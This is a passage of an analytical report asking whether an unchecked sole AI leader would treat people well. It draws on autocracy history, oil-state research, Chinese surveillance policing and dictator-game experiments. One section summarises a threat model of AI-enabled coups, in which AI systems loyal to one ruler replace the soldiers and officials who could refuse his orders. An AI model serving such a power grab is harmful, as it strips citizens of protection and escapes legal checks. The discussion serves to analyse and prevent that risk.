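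It also implies that autocrats get worse once they feel safer. New dictators often lose power in their first year or two, and during that time they have reason to behave like democrats. Those who last longer are less likely to lose power than democratic leaders, and Bueno de Mesquita describes them as free to show their true colours. This counts against the hope that a ruler with nothing to fear would become kinder, although none of these rulers had truly secure power.

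In the Congo, Leopold needed the support of only the armed men he paid. He inherited no institutions, so he could have set up any he liked, and he chose to rely on the smallest possible coalition. Bueno de Mesquita expects most rulers to do the same when they get the chance, especially those who can live on natural resources instead of taxing people's work.

Racism is the obvious rival explanation for Leopold's conduct in the Congo. Bueno de Mesquita tries to rule it out with Mobutu Sese Seko, the army officer who ruled the independent Congo, which he renamed Zaire, from 1965 to 1997. Like Leopold in the Congo, Mobutu relied on a small coalition of supporters and robbed and terrorised the country. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, report that he amassed about five billion dollars while income per person at least halved, and that in 1977 his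 relatives took 71 million dollars from the national bank for themselves. Mobutu was Congolese, so racism towards the Congolese cannot explain his conduct.

But two rulers of one country are a small sample, and Mobutu took over a state that Leopold and the Belgians had built to extract wealth. His record also doesn't rule out racism as a factor under Leopold, who could treat Africans in ways that few Europeans would have accepted for themselves. France was a republic with an elected parliament, yet its rubber companies on the other side of the Congo river also took hostages and forced people to work. French ministers served the voters who could remove them and showed little public spirit towards the Congolese, who could not.

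Leopold's record also casts doubt on the idea that ownership makes a ruler careful. Rizio and Skali summarise a model by De Luca, Litina and Sekeris (2015) in which an autocrat who owns a large part of the economy promotes growth because he profits from it. Leopold claimed nearly all the land in the Congo and wrecked its economy. The rubber vines took little investment, and plantations in Asia would soon produce rubber more cheaply, so he could make more by extracting as much as he could quickly. Ownership gives a ruler a reason to protect the people on his land only if his profits depend on their wellbeing.

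Selectorate theory is least informative about the kind of ruler this report considers. It assumes that leaders want to stay in office and then to control as much money as possible. A ruler who needed almost nobody's support could spend nearly all of that money as he pleased, so what happened would depend on his own wishes. Bueno de Mesquita accepts that such a ruler might do good works, but he thinks that few autocrats have been civic-minded and that most of those few had bad ideas about how to help. Mao Zedong seems to have wanted to improve the lives of China's poor, but his Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions of them.

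### The damage a century later

Lowes and Montero measured the lasting effects of the rubber companies by comparing villages on either side of the borders of the Abir and Anversoise concessions. Europeans knew little of the interior in 1892, so the contracts defined each concession by a river basin. Villages just inside and just outside the border had similar soil, rainfall and customs, but only those inside came under the rubber companies. If people on the two sides live differently today, the concession is the most likely cause. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

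Health surveys from 2007 and 2014 covered about 4,300 people living within 100 kilometres of the concession borders. People just inside had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than people just outside, and the average was about five years. They were also about 26% less wealthy, and women and children were shorter for their age. The concessions had lasted only 14 years, but the gap was no smaller among younger people than among older ones.

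To find out why, Lowes and Montero questioned 520 people in Gemena, a town on the old Anversoise border where everyone is a migrant or descended from migrants. They compared those whose ancestors lived inside the concession with those whose ancestors lived outside it. Village chiefs inside were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and they did less to maintain roads and schools or settle disputes. Lowes and Montero trace this to the sentries, who replaced independent chiefs with men who would enforce the quotas and whose successors often inherited the position. People from inside the concession were also more trusting and more willing to share money. Lowes and Montero suggest that villagers learned to rely on one another because they could not rely on their chiefs, and that this may have made it easier for bad chiefs to stay.

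Because river basins might differ from their surroundings for other reasons, Lowes and Montero repeated the comparison at the edges of the country's other major basins and mostly found smaller gaps. The surveys blur people's exact locations, so they also dropped everyone within ten kilometres of the border, and the results held. No records exist of migration during the rubber years, so they cannot rule out that the ablest people fled, but they calculate that a great many would have had to leave to account for the whole gap. A more basic limit is that their method compares victims of the rubber companies with neighbours who also lived under the Free State, so it does not capture the harm that Leopold did to both.

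The damage from Leopold's rule outlasted him because he had destroyed the local institutions that might have repaired it. It lasted even though his successors did not share his aims and no machine enforced his wishes after he died.

### The East India Company in Bengal

No AI company has ruled a country, but a trading company, the English East India Company, has. The business scholar Gautam Mukunda compares AI companies to it in a Bloomberg column that Investor.bg published in Bulgarian. The company was founded in 1600 and in 1765 won the right to collect the taxes of Bengal. It increased those taxes during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed at least one million people and perhaps as many as ten million. It minted coins, ran courts and eventually commanded about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army, and it was accountable only to its shareholders. Parliament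 was slow to intervene, partly because nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons in the 1770s owned the company's shares or took its money. Parliament gained leverage in 1772, when the company was close to bankruptcy and asked the government for a loan. It lent the company £1.4 million and, in the Regulating Act of 1773, put a governor-general and a council in charge of Bengal and set up a supreme court in Calcutta. An Act of 1784 placed the company's political decisions under a board of ministers. Britain took over the company's territory and army only in 1858, after a major uprising in India. The government could impose these controls because the company was never as powerful in Britain as it was in India, whereas a sole AI leader might well be strongest in its own country's capital.

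### Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore

People who think a ruler with few checks can govern well usually mention Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990. Income per person rose from about $500 in 1965, when the island separated from Malaysia, to nearly $12,000 in 1990. By then more than four in five Singaporeans lived in government-built flats, and the country was known for honest officials. Bueno de Mesquita names Lee and China's Deng Xiaoping as examples of civic-minded autocrats.

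Lee removed or weakened many of the checks on him. His government could detain people without trial, and it held the opposition politician Chia Thye Poh from 1966 to 1989. Ministers sued their critics for defamation. Newspapers needed a government licence. Lee's People's Action Party held every seat in parliament from 1968 to 1981. In 1988 the Privy Council in London, then Singapore's highest court, found that Singapore's courts had done a grievous injustice to J. B. Jeyaretnam, the best-known opposition leader. Parliament started cutting back appeals to London the next year and abolished them in 1994.

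Voters still had some influence. Lee's party held regular elections and counted the votes honestly, although it made life hard for anyone who stood against it. In 1983 Lee warned that educated women were having too few children and that the nation's talent would decline. The next year his government gave the children of mothers with degrees priority for places at good schools. Lee was certain to win the election of December 1984, but his party's share of the vote fell by about 13 points, and the government dropped the scheme in 1985. 80,000 Hours worries that a kind despot would never question his own moral views, but in this case voters challenged Lee's views and made him abandon a policy based on his private theory of heredity.

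Lee also needed his citizens. Singapore had no oil and hardly any farmland, so it depended on trade and on foreign manufacturers, who could leave if workers were unskilled, officials took bribes or judges ignored contracts. From 1967 the country relied on conscripts for its defence. Selectorate theory would predict that a ruler in that position would provide schools, housing and clean government, whatever his character. Unskilled foreign workers, who could not vote and whom the government could easily replace, fared worse. From the 1970s they needed official permission to marry a Singaporean.

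Lee also did not rule alone. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) classes Singapore under his party as an "institutionalized" autocracy, one in which a party or other body shares power with the leader. Rizio and Skali class it as largely autocratic with some democratic features. Lee handed over the premiership in 1990 but stayed in the cabinet until 2011.

Lee Kuan Yew was a capable ruler who governed well for most Singaporeans, but he did so under pressure from weak elections, a ruling party, nervous investors and a shortage of resources. His record doesn't show what he would have done without those pressures. It is also hard to tell how much of Singapore's growth he caused, because Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea grew about as fast in the same decades under quite different governments.

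### Counting the good autocrats

One ruler's record cannot settle whether autocrats are benevolent, and people tend to remember the successful ones. NYU DRI's *Solving the mystery of the benevolent autocrat* points out that many of the countries with the fastest growth had autocrats, but so did the countries with the worst growth, so looking only at the fastest leads people to conclude wrongly that autocracy helps. It says that "for every Lee Kuan Yew, there is a Jean-Bédel Bokassa". Bokassa ruled the Central African Republic and crowned himself emperor in 1977 at a cost of some 30 million dollars. He had schoolchildren arrested and killed for protesting against uniforms that his wife's company made.

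In *Benevolent Autocrats*, the economist William Easterly (2011) considers three explanations of why growth varies more under autocracy than under democracy. Autocrats may have enough power for their virtues and vices to affect growth. Autocratic systems may differ from one another for reasons unrelated to who is in charge. Or democracies may be better at absorbing outside shocks, such as a fall in export prices. If good and bad rulers caused this variation, growth should differ mostly from one ruler to the next. Easterly found that it varies far more within a single ruler's term, and concluded that theory and evidence do not support the idea of the benevolent autocrat.

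Rizio and Skali looked for such rulers individually by matching annual economic growth in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010 to the person in power. They counted a ruler as an autocrat if the country scored below 6 on a democracy scale from −10 to 10, a threshold that includes many half-democratic regimes. For each autocrat, they tested whether growth during the term was above or below average by more than chance would easily explain. Even if rulers made no difference, about 2.5% of them should pass the test for good growth by chance, and another 2.5% the test for bad growth.

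Of the 661 autocrats Rizio and Skali studied, 3.3% met the test for good economic growth. That is about 22 rulers, when about 17 would be expected by chance, and the difference is too small to mean anything. But 6.8%, or about 45, met the test for bad growth. The pattern was similar among autocrats who ruled for more than ten years, of whom 2.1% met the test for good growth and 5.8% the test for bad growth. It also held when they ignored a ruler's first two years or allowed nine years for policies to take effect.

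They then checked whether the few successful autocrats deserved credit for the growth. Growth was no different in the five or ten years after each of them took power than in the years just before, so these rulers seem to have taken over economies that were already growing fast. Growth did fall after the bad ones took over.

The main count compares each autocrat with a worldwide average and ignores differences between countries, so a ruler who inherits a stagnant economy may look bad. It also assumes that growth is equally erratic everywhere. Blattman and colleagues show that growth is more erratic in autocracies, so more than 2.5% of autocrats would pass each test by luck. This makes the number of good autocrats even less impressive, but some of the bad ones may only have been unlucky. Easterly and Pennings call the average growth rate during a leader's tenure "largely useless" for measuring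 what the leader contributed. Rizio and Skali admit that their approach is naive, and chose it because it exaggerates the influence of leaders and should therefore favour the benevolent autocrat. Their comparison of the years before and after a ruler took power is better evidence.

Economists also disagree about whether autocrats affect growth more than other leaders. Jones and Olken (2005) studied leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since such deaths have little to do with the economy. According to Rizio and Skali, Jones and Olken found that growth changed after the deaths of autocrats but not of democratic leaders, although their method could not show whether the leaders had done good or harm. Easterly and Pennings find that leaders of non-democratic countries are no more likely than democratic leaders to have a detectable effect.

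Economic growth is a poor measure of benevolence. Rizio and Skali point out that a selfish ruler may promote growth for personal gain, so their figures probably overstate how many autocrats were benevolent. Their count could also miss some benevolent rulers, since one who stopped torturing prisoners or gave up power peacefully would be counted only if the economy also grew.

Blattman and colleagues asked whether autocrats with fewer checks do worse. They separated institutionalised autocracies, such as Singapore or China after Mao, from personalist ones, such as Mobutu's Zaire, where one person or a small elite holds power. Between 1961 and 2010, average growth was 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37% in personalist ones. An extra percentage point of growth each year for fifty years makes a country about 64% richer than it would otherwise have been.

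Blattman and colleagues then controlled for lasting differences between countries, for worldwide events and for the economic trouble that often precedes a change of regime. Institutionalised autocracies still did about as well as democracies. Personalist autocracies did significantly worse in three of seven versions of the test, depending on the measure of personal power. Those measures agree poorly with one another, and the study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. On some measures personalist regimes had less private investment, and on others fewer children in school and more child deaths. Blattman and colleagues also suggest that subordinates tell personalist rulers what they want to hear. Cotton-Barratt expects the same behaviour to mislead an AI project with too much power.

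Rizio and Skali describe a model by the economists Besley and Kudamatsu (2008) that offers an explanation for the difference. In the model, an autocrat governs well when the group that put him in power can replace him with another of its members and keep its own position. If he entrenches himself, the group can no longer punish him for bad results. A sole AI leader with unchecked power would have no group able to replace it.

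## States that need little from their citizens

Lee Kuan Yew depended on Singaporeans' skills and military service, and most governments depend on their citizens in similar ways. Several writers on AI argue that this dependence explains much of the decent treatment people get from governments, and that advanced AI could end that dependence. A sole AI leader might be the first ruler who could govern with almost no one's help.

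### The argument step by step

1. Governments pay for schools, clinics, roads and courts partly because healthy, educated and secure people produce more, pay more tax and fight better.
2. People can withhold their work, taxes and military service, so governments have to listen to them.
3. AI systems and robots could do the work, bring in the revenue and fight the wars.
4. A government could then neglect and ignore its citizens at little cost to itself, and sooner or later many governments would.

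A ruler's dependence on people's labour does not by itself protect them. Leopold needed Congolese labour, but his agents could get it with rifles and hostages because a guard could weigh the rubber each man brought in. Force works less well on engineers, nurses and teachers, whose work is harder to measure and easier to do badly on purpose. The argument that dependence protects citizens therefore applies best to modern economies, which rely on skilled and mostly willing work.

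In *Is democracy a fad?*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2021) uses this reasoning to explain why democracy spread when it did. He draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who ask when a ruling class will accept elections. Landowners have much to fear from poor voters, whose votes could break up their estates with little loss of production. Factory owners have less to fear, because factories are hard to divide and the owners can threaten to build the next one elsewhere, and they profit from the schools that voters want. Industrialisation also made the demands of the poor harder to refuse. The poor lived in cities, where crowds gather easily, many served in mass armies, and unrest in one industry could stop production in others.

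Automation would reverse most of these changes. Strikes and draft refusal would lose their force, and machines might put down protests. If most people lived on welfare payments, voters would probably demand much more redistribution, and the rich would no longer get better workers in return for it. The rich would then have more to lose from democracy, and ending it would be less risky for them. Garfinkel adds that states have existed for about five thousand years and democracy has been common for only about two hundred, so its recent success is weak evidence that it will last. He expects it to recede within the next several centuries. He also warns that theories about the spread of democracy are hard to confirm and that this theory leaves out culture.

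In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) think the change could begin within a few years. In their view, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. Silicon Valley firms gave programmers free meals and laundry because programmers were scarce. Parents may always want human teachers, but a state that gains nothing from educated workers has no financial reason to fund schools. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If that share became much larger and came mainly from AI, Drago and Laine would see it as a sign that governments were losing their reason to invest in people.

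They add that a country taxing its AI companies to give everyone an income might fall behind one that did not. A sole leader with a decisive strategic advantage would not face this competitive pressure.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that citizens could lose their influence without anyone seizing power or deciding to neglect them, through ordinary decisions by companies and ministries to replace people with cheaper and better machines. For over a century, about 60% of American output has gone to pay for labour, and workers' spending gives companies a reason to make what people want. People also staff the state, and a judge or police officer can apply a rule leniently or refuse an order. If AI took over these jobs, elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to propose, write and explain laws. Politicians could lose control too, so a leader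 who set out to rule kindly might end up deciding very little.

In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021), the political scientist Carles Boix is more hopeful about rich democracies. He accepts that AI may divide owners and highly skilled workers from everyone else and cause unrest, but thinks faster growth and capable democratic governments may reduce the harm. His argument depends on governments that still answer to voters, so it does not apply to a ruler with unchecked power.

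### A selfish government in numbers

A small model makes the argument more exact. It is an illustration with made-up numbers, not an estimate.

Suppose a purely selfish government spends g dollars a year on each citizen's schooling and health. This raises the citizen's output by 2k√g, where k measures how much the economy needs skilled people. Because of the square root, each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The government taxes output at a rate t, so it collects another 2tk√g. One more dollar of spending brings in tk/√g in extra tax, and the government raises spending until that falls to one dollar, at g = (tk)².

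The table compares an economy that needs people's skills (k = 200) with one in which machines do most of the work (k = 20), both with a 30% tax rate.

| Per citizen, in dollars a year | k = 200 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Government spending (g) | 3,600 | 36 |
| Extra output | 24,000 | 240 |
| Extra tax | 7,200 | 72 |
| Government's profit | 3,600 | 36 |
| Citizen's gain after tax | 16,800 | 168 |

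When people's work becomes a tenth as productive, spending on them falls to a hundredth of what it was. The formula does not include the government's other income, so a selfish government that became a thousand times richer from AI would still spend 36 dollars on each citizen.

Real governments also spend because of votes, fear of revolt and concern for people. Suppose these together make spending worth an extra 2v√g to the ruler. The ruler's best choice is then g = (tk + v)². If v is 54, the government spends 12,996 dollars when k is 200 and 3,600 when k is 20. Once people's work loses its value, spending depends almost entirely on v. An unchecked ruler need not worry about votes or revolt, so its v comes only from its concern for people.

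But k might not fall. AI tools that make people more productive would raise it, and even a selfish government would then spend more. This is why Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that assists workers rather than replacing them.

### Evidence from oil states

Some governments already get much of their income from rents on a resource, usually oil, rather than from taxing their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, according to Drago and Laine, who expect states funded by AI to face similar incentives.

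The political scientist Michael Ross published the best-known test in 2001. He compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. This held outside the Middle East too. Ross suggested that governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out benefits, so people demand less of a say. He also suggested that these governments can pay for larger security forces, and that oil wealth may not move people into the educated, specialised jobs that help them organise. In his 2012 book *The Oil Curse*, he reported that developing countries without oil had become more democratic since about 1980, while oil producers mostly had not.

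Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons may confuse cause and effect. The Gulf monarchies, for example, existed before oil was found there. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over time, using data that reached back as far as 1800, and found no pattern of countries becoming less democratic as they came to rely more on natural resources. In many of their tests, resources seemed to help democracy slightly.

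Jørgen Andersen and Ross re-examined that work in 2014 and argued that it averaged two different periods. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies ran most of the oil industry in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry, just as prices soared, and the money went to rulers. Andersen and Ross found that oil had hindered democracy only since then. Their account fits the argument about dependence better than the claim that resources are bad for politics, because oil frees a ruler from needing taxpayers only once the ruler collects the income. With AI, it would matter whether the profits went to a government or stayed with a company and its owners.

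Oil money can have different effects on how rulers treat people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and one autocrat ruled each country from then on. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small entourage kept the oil money.

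Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threats each ruler faced. Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970 during a left-wing rebellion, which gave him good reason to win people over. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of rebellion would protect anyone from a ruler with advanced AI. A regime that gives way under threat can return to repression when the threat passes, and AI surveillance might detect a revolt long before it became dangerous.

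Equatorial Guinea is a puzzle under the model, because a greedy ruler with an oil field could still profit from educating his people and should want both kinds of income. Drago and Laine ask why a government would tax people when it can get money from the ground, but doing both could bring in more. Eibl and Hertog suggest that rulers forgo the extra money because educated people are harder to control, although they also expect welfare spending to have a lower return in a resource economy. Oil booms can also shrink other industries by pushing up wages and the exchange rate, which lowers the value of skills outside the oil sector.

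Oil states are an imperfect test of how an AI leader would treat people. Their citizens could still do valuable work. Advanced AI might make that work worthless, which is a reason to expect worse neglect. But a ruler whose machines could easily put down a revolt would have less reason to keep people ignorant. He would also have less reason to buy them off, as Qaboos did.

Norway and Botswana show that a state can have resource wealth and still serve its people. Before it found oil, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, a working legal system and an active press. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Botswana discovered diamonds in 1967, a year after independence. Its elected governments took a large share of the profits through a joint venture with the mining company De Beers and spent heavily on schools, roads and clinics.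 In 2024 voters removed the party that had governed since independence, and it handed over power peacefully.

Botswana's government treated a small minority much worse. From 1997 it moved San hunter-gatherers out of the Central Kalahari Game Reserve, where many of them had always lived. The San had too few votes to stop the removals, but they could still go to court, and in 2006 the High Court ruled that the government had removed them unlawfully.

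Norway and Botswana both had working institutions before the money arrived, and this may be the general pattern. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Neither Norway nor Botswana could do without its citizens, though. More than two thirds of Norwegian revenue comes from sources other than oil. The two countries are therefore good evidence that institutions can control a rich government that still needs its people, but weaker evidence about a government that does not.

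Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. When oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, so residents received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017, ruling that the dividend depended on the yearly budget like other spending. Alaskans could at least vote against Walker, who abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018. A sole AI leader might promise everyone a dividend from its profits, but people could not vote it out if it cut the payments.

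### Soldiers and votes

Rulers have also needed people to fight for them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive partly because they relied on their citizens' taxes and military service.

The economists Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni modeled why a ruling class might offer its soldiers the vote rather than money. In the model, conscripts fight hard only if they expect to gain from it. Rulers can promise to share their wealth after the war, but by then they may have no reason to pay. Giving conscripts the vote makes the promise credible, because voters can award themselves the money. Rulers do this when the foreign threat is moderate. A weak threat isn't worth a concession, and a very strong one can make the promise credible without votes.

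British history fits this account fairly well. About two in five men could not vote before the First World War. The Representation of the People Act of 1918 gave the vote to nearly all men aged 21 or over, to men aged 19 or over who had served in the war, and to many women over 30. It also barred most conscientious objectors from voting for five years.

Mass armies probably strengthened demands for the vote in some countries, but they did not guarantee it and were not always needed for it. Imperial Germany had a large conscript army and let all men over 25 vote, but the parliament they elected could not dismiss the government. The Soviet Union had one of the largest conscript armies in history and no free elections. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime.

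Armies later became smaller, which offers a partial test of what happens when a government stops needing something from its people. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 and concluded that railways had made mass armies possible and that accurate long-range weapons later made them less useful. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from anyone. The United States had lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote, and 18-year-olds kept that right when the draft ended. Rights can therefore outlast the need that helped create them. But both governments still needed their citizens' work and taxes, and neither could simply have cancelled elections.

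Public schooling complicates the argument. Kulveit and colleagues treat it as a response to a state's need for able workers and soldiers, and cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan. But Paglayan found that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schooling after civil wars, because rulers who had just faced a revolt wanted to teach children obedience. On this account, some public services come from a ruler's fear of the population, and a ruler with nothing to fear would lose that motive as well.

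### Rulers without human supporters

Soldiers and officials can also protect people by refusing orders. In August 1991 Communist hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. The KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days of starting.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove that protection. AI systems loyal to one ruler might fight, administer and work for him, so he could replace his human supporters, including the close allies who had helped him take power. If selectorate theory is right that rulers serve the people whose support they need, this ruler would no longer need to serve anyone.

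Davidson and his co-authors expect officials and the public to press for AI systems that follow the law, so they do not expect the systems to obey leaders blindly by default. They give several reasons why that pressure might fail. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so a demand that military robots obey him can sound reasonable. Engineers may struggle to specify what a system should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal. In a war, a government may use the systems before anyone has finished checking them. In a scenario that combines all three, an army buys robots at a time of rising tension and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first.

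Their claim depends on obedient AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and on robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. Until the replacement was complete, the ruler would still need engineers, officers and suppliers, who might refuse to help replace themselves. Forethought therefore recommends that governments act early by buying military AI from several companies and ensuring that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup.

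### Facial recognition in Chinese policing

The best evidence that AI already helps governments control people with fewer staff comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied purchases of facial-recognition systems by local police and other security agencies. It used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. It also searched about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between security agencies and facial-recognition companies. In one of these contracts, from 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

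Local governments bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have increased both. To rule this out, the economists looked at unrest they could predict partly from local weather, because thunder or heavy rain affects whether people protest but gives the police no obvious reason to buy software. Purchases rose after this unrest too, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

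They then tested whether the technology worked by comparing how prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, responded to weather that usually brings more unrest. In prefectures whose police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, that weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where police had also bought many cameras, its effect was at least halved. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. The estimate of a quarter is fairly uncertain, since it met only a loose standard of statistical significance in two of the four versions of the test.

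Police departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. This is a small step towards a government that needs fewer people to keep order. The contracts also paid for better technology. Companies that won a contract after a period of unrest produced about 49% more software within two years than they otherwise would have, including products for ordinary customers.

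Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their evidence ends in 2020 and covers only one kind of AI, so it cannot show how much more a government could do with later systems. In work published in 2023, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. These imports coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, though this does not prove the imports caused it.

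The political scientist Xu Xu studied government spending, which Beraja and colleagues did not measure, in a 2021 paper on an earlier Chinese police project that linked databases and other digital surveillance tools. The police introduced the project in different counties at different times, so Xu could compare counties that had it with those still waiting. Local governments that had it spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public services. Xu argues that officials have to keep everyone reasonably content when they cannot identify their opponents, but need only arrest those opponents once they can identify them. Services got worse even though the databases did not make anyone's work less valuable. In the terms of the model, v fell while k stayed the same.

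## Experiments that give people power over others

Many rulers have abused power, but most of them wanted it before they had it, so we can't tell from their records whether power makes people worse or worse people are more likely to seek it. Psychologists and economists can test whether power makes people worse by assigning it at random. If the people who receive it then behave worse than the people who don't, a difference in character cannot be the reason.

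### Dividing money with someone who cannot object

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one player some money, and that player decides how much to share with a stranger, who has no say. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, combined more than a hundred of these experiments and found that players gave away 28% on average. About 36% gave nothing, 17% split the money equally and 5% gave all of it.

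The ultimatum game adds a rule that the stranger can reject the offer, in which case neither player gets anything. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen combined the results of experiments with this game in 2004 and found an average offer of 40% of the money. So people offer more when the other person can punish them, but they still give much of that amount without the threat.

Giving in the dictator game shrinks when nobody is watching. In 1994 Elizabeth Hoffman and her colleagues ran the game so that not even the experimenter could tell who had given what, and giving fell by about half. Giving also shrinks when players can take money from the other person. When the economist John List let some players take a dollar as well as give, the share who gave anything dropped from 71% to 35%. Zhang and Ortmann rechecked Engel's data in 2014 and found his results robust with one important exception.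 Engel had reported that an option to take made no significant difference, but they found that it clearly reduced giving. Players seem to judge their own decency by comparison with the other choices they have, and a ruler with unchecked power has far worse choices available than keeping ten dollars.

Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson (2020), in *Are Women More Generous Than Men?*, collected data on 15,016 players and found that women gave four percentage points more than men, a small gap compared with the one between players who give nothing and players who give half.

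### Leaders with more followers and more options

Every dictator in a dictator game has the same power. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) separately varied two parts of a leader's power, which were how many people the leader had under them and how many choices the leader had about what to do to those people.

Their first experiment used 478 students at a Swiss business school, 162 of them as leaders. Each leader started from a default payment, for example 220 points for the leader and 190 for a single follower. The leader could keep the default, give up 10 points so that the followers gained 20, or take 50 extra points while the followers lost 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points while the followers lost 180. Some leaders had one follower and others had three, who split the loss between them. Leaders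 and followers sat in the same room, but nobody knew who was leading whom. Leaders earned between $12 and $21 for about 15 minutes.

The table gives the estimated share of leaders who took extra money at their followers' expense.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The second experiment tested leaders against a standard they had helped to set. Bendahan and colleagues asked the students which option a responsible leader would choose. Only 3% named the one that harmed followers, and the experimenters announced this result to everyone. They then made 168 students leaders of one follower each for 15 rounds. After five rounds, 72 randomly chosen leaders gained two more followers, and after ten rounds they could also choose the fourth option. The other 96 continued with no change.

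Among the leaders who had not endorsed the harmful option, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained power. More than half of the leaders without extra power chose it at least once, so ordinary selfishness explains a good part of the behavior.

The students had filled in a personality questionnaire some weeks earlier. Those who scored as more honest took less at the start, but gaining power did not have a detectably smaller effect on them than on the others.

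Power had its largest effect on leaders with high testosterone, which the team measured in saliva, though it also affected those with low testosterone. With 168 leaders and so many traits in the analysis, this result could easily be due to chance. An experiment with 206 people, half of whom became the "boss" of a group task, gives it some support. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes that study, which attributes the misuse of power to a rise in narcissism among people with high testosterone.

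### Corruption or temptation

Bendahan and colleagues explain their results with a small model. A leader takes an amount x from the followers and earns l for each unit. Society accepts taking up to n. Beyond that point the leader feels bad, and each further unit costs θ(p) in guilt, where p is the leader's power. The leader's satisfaction, leaving out the starting payment, is

lx − θ(p) × max(x − n, 0).

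The leader goes past n only if l is greater than θ(p). Bendahan and colleagues assume that θ falls as power p rises, so a more powerful person feels less guilt for the same act. This assumption expresses Cotton-Barratt's worry formally.

The experiments do not establish that guilt fell. If breaking the standard always causes a leader as much guilt as losing 100 points would, he will refuse to break it for 50 points but agree for 150, with no change in his conscience. The fourth option offered leaders such a larger prize. In the second experiment, the estimated chance that a leader who gained power would choose a harmful option in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% when followers were added, which could be chance, and then to 39% when the fourth option was added. Extra followers mattered more in the first experiment, but each of three followers lost only a third as much as a single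 one, which may have made the choice feel less cruel. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to stealing from taxpayers, where each victim loses little.

Some evidence suggests that power also changes how people think. In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues varied the same two kinds of power among 445 students. Leaders with more followers reasoned about moral problems in a less principled way, and leaders with more discretion over the payments took more for themselves.

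A sole leader might behave badly because power had weakened their conscience or only because they had more to gain. The cause would make little practical difference to the people they ruled, but it matters for predicting who would behave well. If temptation is the main problem, someone with a strong enough conscience could resist it indefinitely.

### Conscience and having to explain oneself

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, looked for such people. They asked participants how important being fair, caring and generous was to their sense of self, which psychologists call moral identity. In their experiment, 102 students wrote about either a time when they had felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each then took up to ten points from a shared pool. Taking more points improved a student's odds of winning $100, but if the students took too many, the pool would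 empty and nobody would win.

In an experiment described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, students who recalled a time when they had power took about 7.5 points if they had a weak moral identity and about 5.5 if they had a strong one. Students who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points regardless of moral identity. A survey of 173 working adults found a similar pattern in how often they admitted to cheating their employer.

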